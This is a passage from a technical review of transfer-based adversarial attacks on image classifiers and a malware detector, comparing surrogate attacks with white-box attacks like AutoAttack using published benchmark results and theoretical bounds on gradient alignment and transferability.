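A surrogate attack can rank models correctly under weaker conditions than it needs to match their white-box figures. The alignment between surrogate and target gradients can be low if it is similar across the targets, or at least varies less than their gradient lengths do. Curvature and pixel limits can reduce the attack's gains if they do so by a similar factor for each target. The models must also keep the same order under a white-box attack when the budget shrinks by the factor $R$. The white-box figures must be sound, because gradient masking in one target could reverse the reference ranking.

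### Variability of the surrogate's loss

Demontis and colleagues add a third factor to gradient length and alignment: how much the surrogate's loss would change if someone retrained it on another sample of the same kind of data. They measure this as the variance of the loss at a given input over different training sets $\mathcal D$:

$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat\ell(x,y)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat\ell(x,y)\big]^2$$

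A surrogate attack moves the image toward a local maximum of the surrogate's loss. If that maximum results from quirks of the surrogate's training set, the target's loss will probably peak somewhere else. Complex surrogates have many such maxima close to the starting image, and the attack tends to get stuck at one of them.

A simple calculation shows how variability lowers alignment. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is the target's gradient plus an accidental part, at right angles to it and $k$ times as long. The alignment is then $1/\sqrt{1+k^2}$, which is 0.71 for $k=1$ and 0.32 for $k=3$. If $k=3$ and an attacker averages the gradients of nine surrogates whose accidental parts are unrelated, the accidental part of the average is a third as long, and the alignment rises from 0.32 to 0.71. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a single, strongly regularised surrogate, trained with a penalty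 that keeps the learned function simple, gives a similar benefit with less computation.

Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, plotted the loss around an image on which an attack had failed to transfer. The attack had ended on a sharp peak in the surrogate's loss, but the altered image barely raised the target's loss. They then fine-tuned the surrogate to match a third model's outputs. The new attack ended in a flatter region and transferred to the target. They chose this image because it showed the effect, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common it is.

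### Tests on digits and malware

Demontis and colleagues first tested their account on handwritten 8s and 9s from MNIST. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a different 5,900, without querying the targets. They then attacked 1,000 test images under $\ell_2$ budgets of up to 5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and repeated the procedure ten times with different data splits.

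They used five learning algorithms, each with weak and strong regularisation. The linear support vector machine (SVM), logistic regression and the ridge classifier produce linear models, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. The other two were an SVM with a curved boundary and a small neural network. The table gives results at $\varepsilon=1$ for the surrogate that worked best on average, a strongly regularised linear SVM. Before any attack, the targets misclassified 1% to 3% of the images.

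| Target (regularisation) | Gradient alignment | Error under white-box attack | Error under transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge (weak) | 0.26 | 100% | 19% |
| Linear SVM (weak) | 0.32 | 96% | 28% |
| Logistic (weak) | 0.42 | 89% | 26% |
| Ridge (strong) | 0.50 | 83% | 17% |
| Logistic (strong) | 0.63 | 60% | 22% |
| Neural network (weak) | 0.67 | 31% | 13% |
| Neural network (strong) | 0.79 | 21% | 14% |
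| Linear SVM (strong) | 0.88 | 19% | 14% |
| Curved SVM (weak) | 0.68 | 17% | 7% |
| Curved SVM (strong) | 0.83 | 10% | 7% |

The two attacks give very different error rates for the most vulnerable targets, but they mostly rank the targets in the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. The table also includes an example of the reversal described above. The weakly regularised ridge classifier's error is 40 points higher than the strongly regularised logistic model's under the white-box attack but slightly lower under the transfer attack, because its alignment with the surrogate is 0.26, compared with 0.63 for the logistic model. The most vulnerable targets here tend to have the lowest alignment with the surrogate, so errors span 90 points under the white-box attack but only 21 under the transfer attack.

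Across all pairs of surrogate and target, the correlation between alignment and the ratio of transfer error to white-box error was 0.91. By the budget rule, a transfer attack with an alignment of about 0.5 should do as well at $\varepsilon=2$ as a white-box attack at $\varepsilon=1$. In the published figures, the transfer and white-box errors at these budgets are 87% and 83% for the strongly regularised ridge target in the table, and 64% and 60% for a strongly regularised logistic surrogate against a logistic target of the same kind. The rule works less well for curved models. The same logistic surrogate has an alignment of 0.51 with the weakly regularised neural network, but the transfer error is 43% and the white-box error is 31%, so the transfer attack did better than the rule implies.

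For each algorithm, the strongly regularised target had shorter gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. It was also usually the better surrogate. At $\varepsilon=2$, attacks built on the strongly regularised linear SVM produced an average error of 69% across the targets, compared with 22% for the weakly regularised one. Cutting the surrogate's training data to a fifth only reduced the 69% to 64%. Attacks transferred less well from surrogates whose loss varied more between training sets, as the third factor implies.

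The second test used DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by features such as the permissions they request. Demontis and colleagues kept 5,000 yes-or-no features and attacked 1,000 malicious apps. The attacker could add up to 30 features but remove none, so that the malware would still work. They counted how many malicious apps evaded a detector that flagged 0.5% of legitimate apps.

Alignment predicted transfer less well here, with a correlation of 0.69 between it and the ratio of transfer to white-box success. With five added features, white-box attacks got 98% of the malware past a weakly regularised linear SVM and 99% past a weakly regularised ridge classifier. A transfer attack from a strongly regularised logistic surrogate got 70% past the SVM and 13% past the ridge classifier, which already missed 8% before any attack. The surrogate's alignment was 0.36 with the SVM and 0.18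 with the ridge classifier, so the higher success against the SVM fits the formula, but the size of the gap would have been hard to guess. The budget counts added features, so it is an $\ell_1$ budget, and the result depends on a handful of features, whereas the cosine also includes thousands of others.

The formula doesn't apply to random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, because they have no useful gradient. Even so, attacks built on nearly every surrogate raised the forests' error on the digits to around 50% at $\varepsilon=1$. One tree tested whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the malware, where the attacker changes only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

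### Curvature and many steps

Most of these targets were linear or nearly so. For a linear score, linearisation is exact, which makes the digit results a favourable test. For a curved loss, the size of the error depends on how quickly the gradient changes. If the gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

$$\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top g\big|\;\le\;\tfrac12\beta\varepsilon^2$$

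In the example with gains of 2.0 and 0.6, a $\beta$ of 4 allows an error of 0.5 either way. The white-box gain is then between 1.5 and 2.5, and the transfer gain is between 0.1 and 1.1. With evenly spread margins, the transfer attack could break between 2.5% and 27.5% of the inputs. The same absolute error matters much more for the transfer attack because its expected gain is smaller.

Gradients in image networks change a great deal within the usual attack budgets. Ma and colleagues measured the length of the loss gradient for a ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, before and after a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. The average rose eightfold, from 0.056 on the original images to 0.453 on the attacked ones. For a vision transformer, it tripled. A formula that uses only the gradient at the original image therefore can't accurately estimate how much such an attack increases the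 loss.

The gradient's direction also changes during an attack. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) took ten pairs of VGG-19 image classifiers, ran an iterative gradient attack on one model in each pair, and compared the two models' gradients at every step. After the first few steps, the two gradients became less aligned as the attack continued.

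One cause is the class probabilities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the class scores is $p-y$, where $p$ holds the model's predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The attack makes the surrogate's $p$ wrong faster than the target's, so the two gradients become less alike. The next step then suits the target less, which widens the gap further. The other cause is that different internal units are active in the two models. Transfer improved markedly when Li and colleagues replaced either the surrogate's probabilities or its active units with the target's. The probabilities seemed to matter more in the early steps and the active units slightly more at the end.

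A white-box attack recomputes the target's true gradient at each step, so this drift doesn't affect it. More steps can still help a transfer attack as long as the alignment stays positive, but the alignment at the original image overstates how well later steps will work. The drift may be why success on the target peaked so early in the Suya et al. run described earlier.

### Alignment on a closed target

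Computing $R$ requires the target's gradient, and anyone who has that can run the white-box attack instead. Demontis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can't measure alignment directly on a closed model, so they suggest using strongly regularised surrogates as a rule of thumb.

A more basic difficulty is that a transfer test measures only the product $\|g\|R$. A gradient of length 4 with an alignment of 0.1 gives a transfer gain of 0.2 at $\varepsilon=0.5$, and so does a gradient of length 0.4 with perfect alignment. The white-box gains, however, are 2.0 and 0.2. With the same margins as before, a white-box attack would break 50% of the first model's inputs and 5% of the second's, while the transfer attack would break 5% of both. Testing more images would make the 5% estimate more precise but wouldn't help distinguish the two models. Querying the target's scores can measure the slope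 in other directions, but each comparison covers only one direction, and estimating the whole gradient this way amounts to a query-based attack.

An evaluator could measure alignment on accessible models that resemble the closed target, then assume that the target's alignment is similar. In the digit tests, a single surrogate had alignments from 0.26 to 0.88 with targets that had learned the same task from the same data, so the implied budget correction, $1/R$, ranges from 1.1 to 3.8.

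### Models that fail in different places

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) examined the hypothesis that if two models are both accurate and both vulnerable to attack, adversarial examples for one will fool the other, which would make surrogates much more dependable. They found conditions under which a version of the hypothesis holds and constructed a case in which it fails.

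The favourable case for transfer uses a change to the input that doesn't depend on any model. In an experiment on 3s and 7s from MNIST, every test image was shifted in the direction of the other class's average image. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, a quadratic model's from 99.3% to 51%, and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. Such a shift provably has some chance of fooling any model that meets two conditions: its final layer relies on the difference between the class averages, and its internal features roughly preserve the direction of the shift. All three models met both conditions. A convolutional network failed the second but still misclassified 24% of the shifted images. Because the theorem guarantees only a probability above zero, it can't support an estimate of robust accuracy.

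The counterexample changes two pixels in the centre of each image so that they have opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels, and the sign of the product identifies the class perfectly. A linear model can't compute this product, so it relies on the shape of the digit. An ordinary gradient attack fools the linear model, and changing the central pixels so that their product switches sign fools the quadratic model, but neither attack transfers to the other model. On the original images, attacks transferred between the same two kinds of model more than 60% of the time.

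In the formula's terms, both models have large gradients, but their gradients are barely aligned. A white-box attack shows that each model is fragile, while a transfer attack from one to the other suggests that both are safe. Tramèr and colleagues added the clue by hand and did not establish whether natural data contain anything similar. PubDef, which resists transfer attacks but not white-box ones, shows that deliberate training can produce a comparable gap on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

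Their measurements on ordinary MNIST models gave more reason to expect surrogate attacks to work. An undefended network's decision boundary, where its label changes, was an average $\ell_2$ distance of 1.64 from the input in the direction of an attack on that network. Along the same direction, a second undefended network's boundary differed from the first by 0.32, and an adversarially trained network's by 0.63. An attack of length 5 goes well past all three boundaries, but one that only just crosses the first might not reach the others. This is another reason to expect surrogate and direct attacks to agree better at large budgets.

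### Bounds on transfer

*TRS* (2021) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability that an attack fools both models. The upper bound, for an attack aiming at a particular wrong label, is

$$\Pr(\text{transfer})\;\le\;\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+\overline S}{2}}\Big)-\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

provided that the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on unattacked inputs, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's label before the attack, $B$ is the greatest gradient length, and $\overline S$ is the highest gradient alignment at any input. The square root has a geometric meaning. The direction that serves an attacker best against two gradients lies halfway between them, and its cosine with each is $\sqrt{(1+\overline S)/2}$.

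The bound depends heavily on curvature. Suppose both average losses are 0.1, $\ell_{\min}=4$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $B=2$. With no curvature ($\beta=0$), the bound is 8.7% for gradients at right angles and 9.9% for an alignment of 0.9. With gradients at right angles and $\beta=8$, it rises to 68%. Low alignment alone therefore can't guarantee that attacks won't transfer. If two models' decision boundaries are jagged enough, they can lie very close together even when the models' gradients are at right angles almost everywhere.

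Experiments on ensembles, groups of models that classify jointly, suggest the same thing. An ensemble trained only for low gradient similarity had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.01, while one also trained for smoothness had 50.5%. These were white-box attacks on whole ensembles, so they are only indirect evidence about transfer.

The lower bound would be more useful to an evaluator, because it is meant to guarantee some transfer. *TRS* summarises it as $C-k\sqrt{1-\underline S}$, where $\underline S$ is the lowest alignment at any input, and $C$ and $k$ are positive constants that depend on each model separately. In the full expression, however, $C$ compares a worst case over all inputs for the surrogate with a worst case for the target. If the surrogate and target are the same network, the alignment is 1 but the bound is zero or less, so the theorem guarantees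 no transfer even for a perfect surrogate. Both bounds also assume a finite $\beta$. Networks with the common ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, don't strictly have one, because their gradients jump.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) takes a statistical approach, treating surrogates and targets as draws from two populations of models. For an altered input $\hat x$, let $R_S$ and $R_T$ be the attacker's expected loss, which is low when the attack works, over the surrogate and target populations. Then

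$$R_T(\hat x)=R_S(\hat x)+\big[R_T(\hat x)-R_S(\hat x)\big]$$

The attacker can reduce the first term by using more surrogates and attacking them more effectively. The bracketed term is the transferability gap, which grows when the surrogates come from a different population than the target. Bounding both terms gives a guarantee for the average target in the population, but an evaluator usually wants to know about one particular model, which may be far from that average.

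## Experiments on image classifiers with standard surrogates

Researchers can't predict how well a surrogate's gradients will align with a target's, so they have to measure the gap on real models. The main evidence for image classifiers comes from *RobustBlack*, in which Djilani and colleagues ran AutoAttack and 14 black-box attacks on the same defended ImageNet models.

### The RobustBlack design

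The targets are nine models from the RobustBench ranking. Three are ResNets (a common family of image networks) of different sizes, with ordinary adversarial training. Four are much larger networks, two ConvNeXts and two Swin transformers, whose developers added extensive pretraining, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging to adversarial training. The last two are a small vision transformer with extra convolutional layers at the input, and an ensemble that combines a robust model with an ordinarily trained one. Djilani and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 for the main results.

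Ten of the black-box attacks are pure transfer attacks. Most are variants of PGD designed to avoid overfitting the surrogate. MI-FGSM, for example, adds momentum to the steps, and TI-FGSM smooths the gradient so that the result depends less on exact pixel positions. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and attacks the snapshots collected during that training. UAP, unlike the others, looks for a single change that works on most images. For nine of the ten, the surrogate was an undefended WideResNet50-2. The tenth, SGM, works only with ResNet or DenseNet surrogates.

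The other four attacks query the target:

- **Square** is the random search from AutoAttack, here with 1,000 queries per image instead of AutoAttack's 5,000.
- **SignFlip** also gets 1,000 queries but sees only the target's labels, not its scores.
- **BASES** is a hybrid attack that uses the target's feedback to reweight ten undefended surrogates.
- **TREMBA** is a hybrid attack that searches among patterns from a generator trained on four undefended surrogates.

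The table gives success rates in per cent at 4/255 for the seven targets with published figures for every attack. The averages are over the ten transfer attacks.

| Target | AutoAttack | Transfer attacks, range | Transfer attacks, average | BASES | TREMBA | SignFlip | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.53 | 0.86–2.27 | 1.48 | 2.36 | 4.06 | 4.60 | 20.58 |
| ResNet50 | 43.84 | 1.02–2.92 | 2.02 | 2.83 | 3.56 | 4.29 | 16.05 |
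| WideResNet50-2 | 42.87 | 0.93–2.78 | 1.77 | 2.35 | 3.22 | 3.79 | 15.09 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01 | 0.19–1.04 | 0.75 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 8.90 |
| Swin-B | 27.14 | 0.16–0.91 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 8.71 |
| Swin-L | 25.98 | 0.21–1.14 | 0.69 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.65 | 8.65 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95 | 0.18–1.07 | 0.63 | 1.16 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 8.56 |

### The level on defended models

The two kinds of attack have very different absolute success rates. AutoAttack succeeds on 43.84% of images for the adversarially trained ResNet50, about 15 times the best transfer attack's 2.92%. For Swin-L, AutoAttack's rate is 25.98%, about 23 times the best transfer attack's 1.14%.

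Converting these success rates into robust accuracies requires some guesswork about which images they cover. *RobustBlack* gives a formula that averages over all images, but AutoAttack's 43.84% success rate fits better with the ResNet50's RobustBench robust accuracy of 34.96% if the rate covers only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which would be about 62% of the total. On that reading, robust accuracy would be about 60% under the best transfer attack, 52% under Square and 35% under AutoAttack.

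More computation would close very little of the gap between the black-box and white-box attacks, even though the transfer attacks took only ten steps and each white-box run in AutoAttack takes 100. Djilani and colleagues tested this at the larger perturbation budget of 16/255. Going from 10 to 50 steps raised MI-FGSM's success rate on the ResNet50 from 11.24% to 13.27% and LGV's from 15.45% to 16.98%. On Swin-L, four of the ten transfer attacks did slightly worse with 50 steps. At 4/255, the researchers gave the two hybrid attacks four times the computation against the ResNet50, and the success rates were 2.56% for BASES and 5.24% for TREMBA.

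### What Square shows

Square uses neither gradients nor a surrogate, but it succeeds on 16.05% of images on the ResNet50, more than five times as many as the best transfer attack. On Swin-L, it succeeds on 8.65%, more than seven times as many. The transfer attacks therefore can't be failing only because they lack access to the target's gradients. On both models, Square's success rate is about 30% of the way from the best transfer attack's to AutoAttack's, and it would probably be closer to AutoAttack's with 5,000 queries.

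Square and the hybrid attacks all get feedback from the target, so comparing them helps to separate the effect of feedback from that of the surrogates. TREMBA can query the target about 4,000 times per image, four times Square's limit, but succeeds on only 3.56% of images for the ResNet50. It searches only a small space of patterns that fool undefended models. BASES has ten surrogates and can reweight them up to 20 times based on the target's outputs, but does slightly worse than LGV, which starts from a single surrogate model and gets no feedback.

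So queries help much less when the attacker uses them to choose among directions taken from undefended models. The most likely explanation is that most of those directions are wrong for an adversarially trained target, which is the low-alignment case from the previous section. Square, TREMBA and BASES also differ in their search methods, so comparing them doesn't fully isolate the effect of the directions. But the SignFlip results support the same conclusion. SignFlip uses only the target's labels, and it beats every transfer attack on all seven models in the table.

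### Larger budgets

Transfer attacks from undefended surrogates succeed more often against defended models at 16/255, four times the standard budget, but remain weak. TI-FGSM's success rate on the ResNet50 rises from 2.81% at 4/255 to 5.62% at 8/255 and 17.95% at 16/255. On Swin-L, it rises from 1.14% to 2.43% and 6.84% at the same budgets.

On all nine defended targets, every transfer attack at 16/255 succeeds less often than AutoAttack at 4/255. A transfer attack therefore needs more than four times the distortion to match the white-box attack. Under the linear formula, that corresponds to a gradient alignment below 0.25, although linearisation is doubtful at a budget this large.

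Many papers on transfer attacks report results only at a perturbation budget of 16/255. Djilani and colleagues argue that testing with such large budgets on undefended targets has made black-box attacks look much stronger than they are. Their own figures support this. LGV succeeds on 99.66% of images against an undefended ResNet50 at 16/255, but on 2.92% against an adversarially trained model of the same architecture at 4/255.

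### Undefended models

On the undefended ResNet50, the same attacks work well even at 4/255. TI-FGSM succeeds on 43.59% of images, MI-FGSM on 57.77% and LGV on 90.11%. UAP is the only transfer attack that does badly, at 8.89%. Djilani and colleagues don't give an AutoAttack figure for this model, but a direct attack on an undefended network usually succeeds on nearly every image, so LGV's success rate is not far below that of a direct attack.

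Transfer attacks thus estimate robustness most accurately on models that have almost none. They also exaggerate how much a defence helps. LGV's success rate is 90.11% on the undefended ResNet50 and 2.92% on the adversarially trained one, so adversarial training seems to prevent about 97% of successful attacks. AutoAttack's success rate on the defended model is 43.84%. If it would have succeeded on almost every image for the undefended model, adversarial training prevents only a little over half of its successful attacks.

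The choice of surrogate also affects results more on undefended targets than on defended ones. In a later experiment, Djilani and colleagues replaced the WideResNet50-2 surrogate with a deeper undefended network, WideResNet-101-2. The success rate of GHOST, an attack that randomly alters the surrogate's internal connections at each step, dropped from 64.53% to 49.36% on the undefended ResNet50 at 4/255. On the defended Swin-L, it went from 0.49% to 0.53%. An evaluator who gets the same tiny success rate on a defended model with two standard surrogates has shown only that both surrogates fail in the same way, not that the model is robust.

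### The choice of transfer attack

The choice of attack algorithm can matter as much as the choice of surrogate. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested most of them under one protocol, with 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Most of the attacks used an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

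Their results don't include a separate white-box reference, but we can assemble one for some targets. One attack used the gradients of four models at once, including VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, so its success on those three is a white-box result. Other attacks used a vision transformer, ViT, as both the surrogate and the target. The table compares these white-box results with four attacks built on the ResNet-50 alone. I-FGSM is essentially PGD without a random start, MEF searches for flat regions of high loss on the surrogate, and OPS averages over many random transformations and perturbations of the image. All figures are percentages at 16/255.

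| Target | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | MEF | OPS | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 33.6 | 53.4 | 94.1 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Inception-v3 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 91.4 | 98.7 | 99.5 |
| ViT | 7.5 | 14.5 | 68.4 | 90.6 | 99.8 |
| Adversarially trained model | 39.7 | 40.6 | 47.6 | 60.9 | not reported |
| HGD (a network cleans the image first) | 5.9 | 17.9 | 86.7 | 98.1 | not reported |
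| DiffPure (a diffusion model cleans the image first) | 8.7 | 13.3 | 44.3 | 88.9 | not reported |

With the surrogate, budget and images fixed, the estimate for ViT ranges from 7.5% to 90.6% depending on the attack method. The weakest method, I-FGSM, succeeds on 99.6% of images against the ResNet-50 surrogate used to build the attack, so an evaluator who checked it only on the surrogate would see nothing wrong. HGD appears to resist either 94% or 2% of attacks, depending on which method is used.

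Someone should repeat the OPS results before relying on them, because their pattern is strange. In the targeted tests, OPS reaches 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, where no other attack exceeds 0.3%, but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. The MEF results support the same point about the choice of attack without relying on OPS.

Even I-FGSM scores 39.7% on the adversarially trained model, but most of this probably reflects errors the model made before the attack, so the row need not contradict Djilani and colleagues. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image, including any that the target already got wrong, and robust models make many such errors. Nearly all the untargeted attacks score between 38% and 51% on this model, regardless of their strength on other models, while nearly all the targeted attacks score close to zero. If about 39% of the images were misclassified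 from the start, MEF's 47.6% would mean success on about 14% of the rest. That is close to LGV's 15.45% on the adversarially trained ResNet50 in *RobustBlack* at the same budget.

Wang and colleagues also found that several newer attacks do worse than older ones when all are run with the same settings. For example, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM average 36.3% and 39.9% across all the targets, while the earlier VMI-FGSM averages 52.7%. They attribute this to unfair comparisons in the original papers, which often left out strong baselines. Someone estimating robustness therefore can't assume that a recent attack is a strong one.

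Two of their recommendations concern details that can change an estimate. They advise saving altered images before testing them, because some studies submit floating-point numbers, whereas a real attacker has to save a picture file with whole-number colour values. They also point out that torchvision, a widely used library of trained models, has updated its ResNets with versions that were trained with stronger data augmentation and resist attack better. Two studies that both attack "ResNet-50" may therefore have attacked different models.

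### Whether the ranking survives

Surrogate-based estimates of robustness could be too high or too low and still rank models correctly. Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness "could serve as a proxy for black-box robustness", because defences that do well against AutoAttack mostly do well against the black-box attacks too.

Their data support this for large differences between defences. AutoAttack succeeds on 43% to 51% of images for the three ordinary ResNets and on 26% to 28% for the four ConvNeXt and Swin models. The transfer attacks have average success rates of 1.5% to 2.0% on the first group and 0.5% to 0.75% on the second. Anyone choosing between the two groups would correctly pick the second from either set of figures.

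Inside each group, the order is much less reliable. AutoAttack's success falls from 50.53% on ResNet18 to 43.84% on ResNet50, but all ten transfer attacks succeed more often on ResNet50. Similarly, AutoAttack succeeds less often on Swin-L than on the smaller Swin-B, but all ten transfer attacks succeed more often. For the ConvNeXts, eight of the ten transfer attacks succeed less often on the larger model, as AutoAttack does. Djilani and colleagues conclude that a larger model within this family brings no benefit against black-box attacks.

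I would not put much weight on the individual reversals.

The differences are small, and the paper's error margins cover variation across three random seeds but not the choice of images. For a single attack, the choice of images alone gives the difference between the two ResNets a standard error of roughly 0.3 points, and most of the differences are between 0.2 and 1 point. On the Swin models, MI-FGSM's 0.37% and 0.56% each correspond to fewer than 30 images. The ten attacks agree, but they are far from ten independent tests because they all use the same images and nine of them share a surrogate.

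The ResNet reversal also disappears at larger budgets. At 8/255, no transfer attack does better on the ResNet50 than on the ResNet18, and at 16/255 only two do. Either the reversal at 4/255 was partly noise, or the order depends on the budget, which the theory allows when models have different margins.

The ensemble is a clearer exception. It ranks second of the nine on RobustBench, and AutoAttack succeeds against it on only 25.48% of images, the lowest rate of all. But MI-FGSM, DI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, VNI-FGSM, SGM, GHOST and BASES all succeed more often on it than on any other defended target, including the ResNet18. BASES reaches 4.77%, compared with 1.26% on Swin-L. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the attacks transfer to the ordinarily trained half of the ensemble because it resembles the surrogates.

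The ten transfer attacks have almost the same average success rate against the ensemble (2.08%) and the adversarially trained ResNet50 (2.02%), but AutoAttack's success rates against the two models differ by 18 percentage points. Someone with only the transfer results couldn't tell that one model is much more robust than the other.

Across all nine models, Spearman's rank correlation between AutoAttack's success and the average success of the transfer attacks is 0.30. Removing the ensemble alone raises it to 0.86. Neither figure is precise with so few models, and the second mostly reflects the wide difference between the ordinary ResNets and the newer defences.

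Square does better, ranking the seven models in the table in the same order as AutoAttack, although the last four are so close together that some of this agreement must be luck. It does better because it finds a fairly constant share of the failures that AutoAttack finds, between 32% and 41% on every model. For the transfer attacks, the average share ranges from 1.9% on Swin-B to 8.2% on the ensemble.

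Among undefended models, the ranking can depend on the choice of surrogate. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, every gradient-based attack built on the ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3, a convolutional network, more often than Swin, a transformer. Nine of the ten attacks designed for transformer surrogates fooled Swin more often. MI-FGSM from the ResNet-50 succeeded 37.4% of the time on Inception-v3 and 28.1% on Swin, while TGR from ViT succeeded 61.4% and 75.1% of the time. The attack algorithms differ as well as the surrogates, but the consistency of the pattern suggests that these rankings partly measure how much each target resembles the surrogate.

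### Other benchmarks

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger set of tests, with 30 transfer attacks and 29 query-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. It counts 14,950 evaluations, each testing one attack method against one target in one setting. Its main purpose was to track progress in black-box attacks rather than to check them against a white-box reference.

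Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred better between models with the same training strategy, which fits the failure of undefended surrogates against adversarially trained targets in *RobustBlack*. They attribute this to models with the same training attending to similar frequencies in the image. They also found that some transfer attacks, including FIA and NAA, need a larger perturbation budget to perform strongly. An attack that performs best at 16/255 may therefore be a poor choice at 4/255.

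Zheng and colleagues found that surrogate-assisted query attacks, including BASES, use queries and the perturbation budget more efficiently. Against the defended models in *RobustBlack*, however, BASES did far worse than Square, which has no surrogate. BASES may well still be efficient in Zheng and colleagues' sense, since it makes only about 20 queries per image. But an evaluator who wants a tight bound on robust accuracy cares about the number of failures found, and surrogates that match the target poorly can make a query attack less effective.

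An earlier study, *Beware the Black-Box* by Mahmood and colleagues (2021), objected that developers test most defences only against white-box attacks. According to Djilani and colleagues, it tested defences for convolutional networks against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. A follow-up on vision transformers suggested that ensembles can improve robustness when attackers lack the model's gradients. That seems to conflict with the result for the ensemble in *RobustBlack*, but the two results are compatible if an ensemble's robustness depends on whether any of its members resembles the attacker's surrogates.

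### Which images fail

Neither Djilani and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how many of the same images different attacks broke. They give only success rates. On the adversarially trained ResNet50, LGV's rate was 2.92% and AutoAttack's was 43.84%, so AutoAttack could have broken all of the images that LGV broke or none of them.

The success rates still limit how much the attacks can overlap. LGV found at most 6.7% of the images that AutoAttack broke on that model, even if AutoAttack broke every image that LGV did. On Swin-L, the best transfer attack found at most 4.4%. Square could have found up to 37% on the first model and 33% on Swin-L. An evaluator who used any single transfer attack in the study to list vulnerable images would miss at least 93% of the known ones.

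The transfer attacks can improve the white-box bound only slightly here. Even if AutoAttack had missed every image on which LGV succeeded, the combined success rate on the ResNet50 would rise only from 43.84% to 46.76%. Computing the actual combined rate would take little extra work, since every attack ran on the same images.

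## Experiments that change the surrogate

Most of the transfer attacks in the previous section used undefended surrogates, which are a poor match for a defended target. An attacker could just as easily download a robust surrogate, because many of the defended models ranked by RobustBench are public. If the mismatch causes most of the gap between transfer and white-box attacks, a robust surrogate should close most of that gap.

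### Robust surrogates against defended targets

Djilani and colleagues tested this at 4/255 on four of their defended ImageNet models (Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L, the ensemble and the ResNet18) and on the undefended ResNet50. They ran each single-surrogate attack twice, once with an ordinarily trained WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate and once with a robust model of the same architecture, so the two surrogates differed only in their training.

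On the four defended targets, robust surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.42 percentage points. AutoAttack's average success rate on these models is 32%. On Swin-L, GHOST's success rate rose from 0.53% to 8.16%, almost as high as the 8.65% that Square achieved with 1,000 queries per image. The hybrid attack BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, still about half of AutoAttack's 25.98%.

The BASES result is probably due in part to a lucky choice of surrogate. Its robust set included Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L that the same developers trained with the same methods, while GHOST's only surrogate was the WideResNet. BASES also queries the target, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its lead over GHOST comes from the queries, the extra surrogate or the similarity between Swin-B and Swin-L.

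Every attack except LGV and UAP showed consistent gains of at least 2 points. Djilani and colleagues suspect that LGV's extra training reduces the surrogate's robustness.

On 1,000 images, the gradients of robust targets were also better aligned with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the target and surrogate had very different architectures and sizes. According to the linear theory, this alignment would explain the higher success rates.

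### The 181-model study

Fenaux and colleagues made a similar comparison on many more models. They used 18 of their 181 models as surrogates and attacked the other 163, of which 83 were defended. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Their robust surrogates were the defended models with the worst, median and best accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. One of their nine transfer attacks was AutoAttack run on a surrogate.

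The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the defended targets lost, on average, under six of the attacks.

| Transfer attack | CIFAR-10, undefended surrogate | CIFAR-10, median robust surrogate | ImageNet, undefended surrogate | ImageNet, median robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNI-FGSM | 3.40 | 17.19 | 1.67 | 8.07 |
| PGN | 3.74 | 16.02 | 1.88 | 7.66 |
| Admix | 4.25 | 15.56 | 2.15 | 7.61 |
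| AutoAttack | 1.59 | 12.77 | 0.92 | 4.75 |
| OPS | 4.61 | 10.12 | 3.67 | 6.77 |
| LGV | 3.06 | 6.37 | 1.94 | 2.54 |
| Average of all nine | 2.54 | 9.00 | 1.70 | 4.22 |

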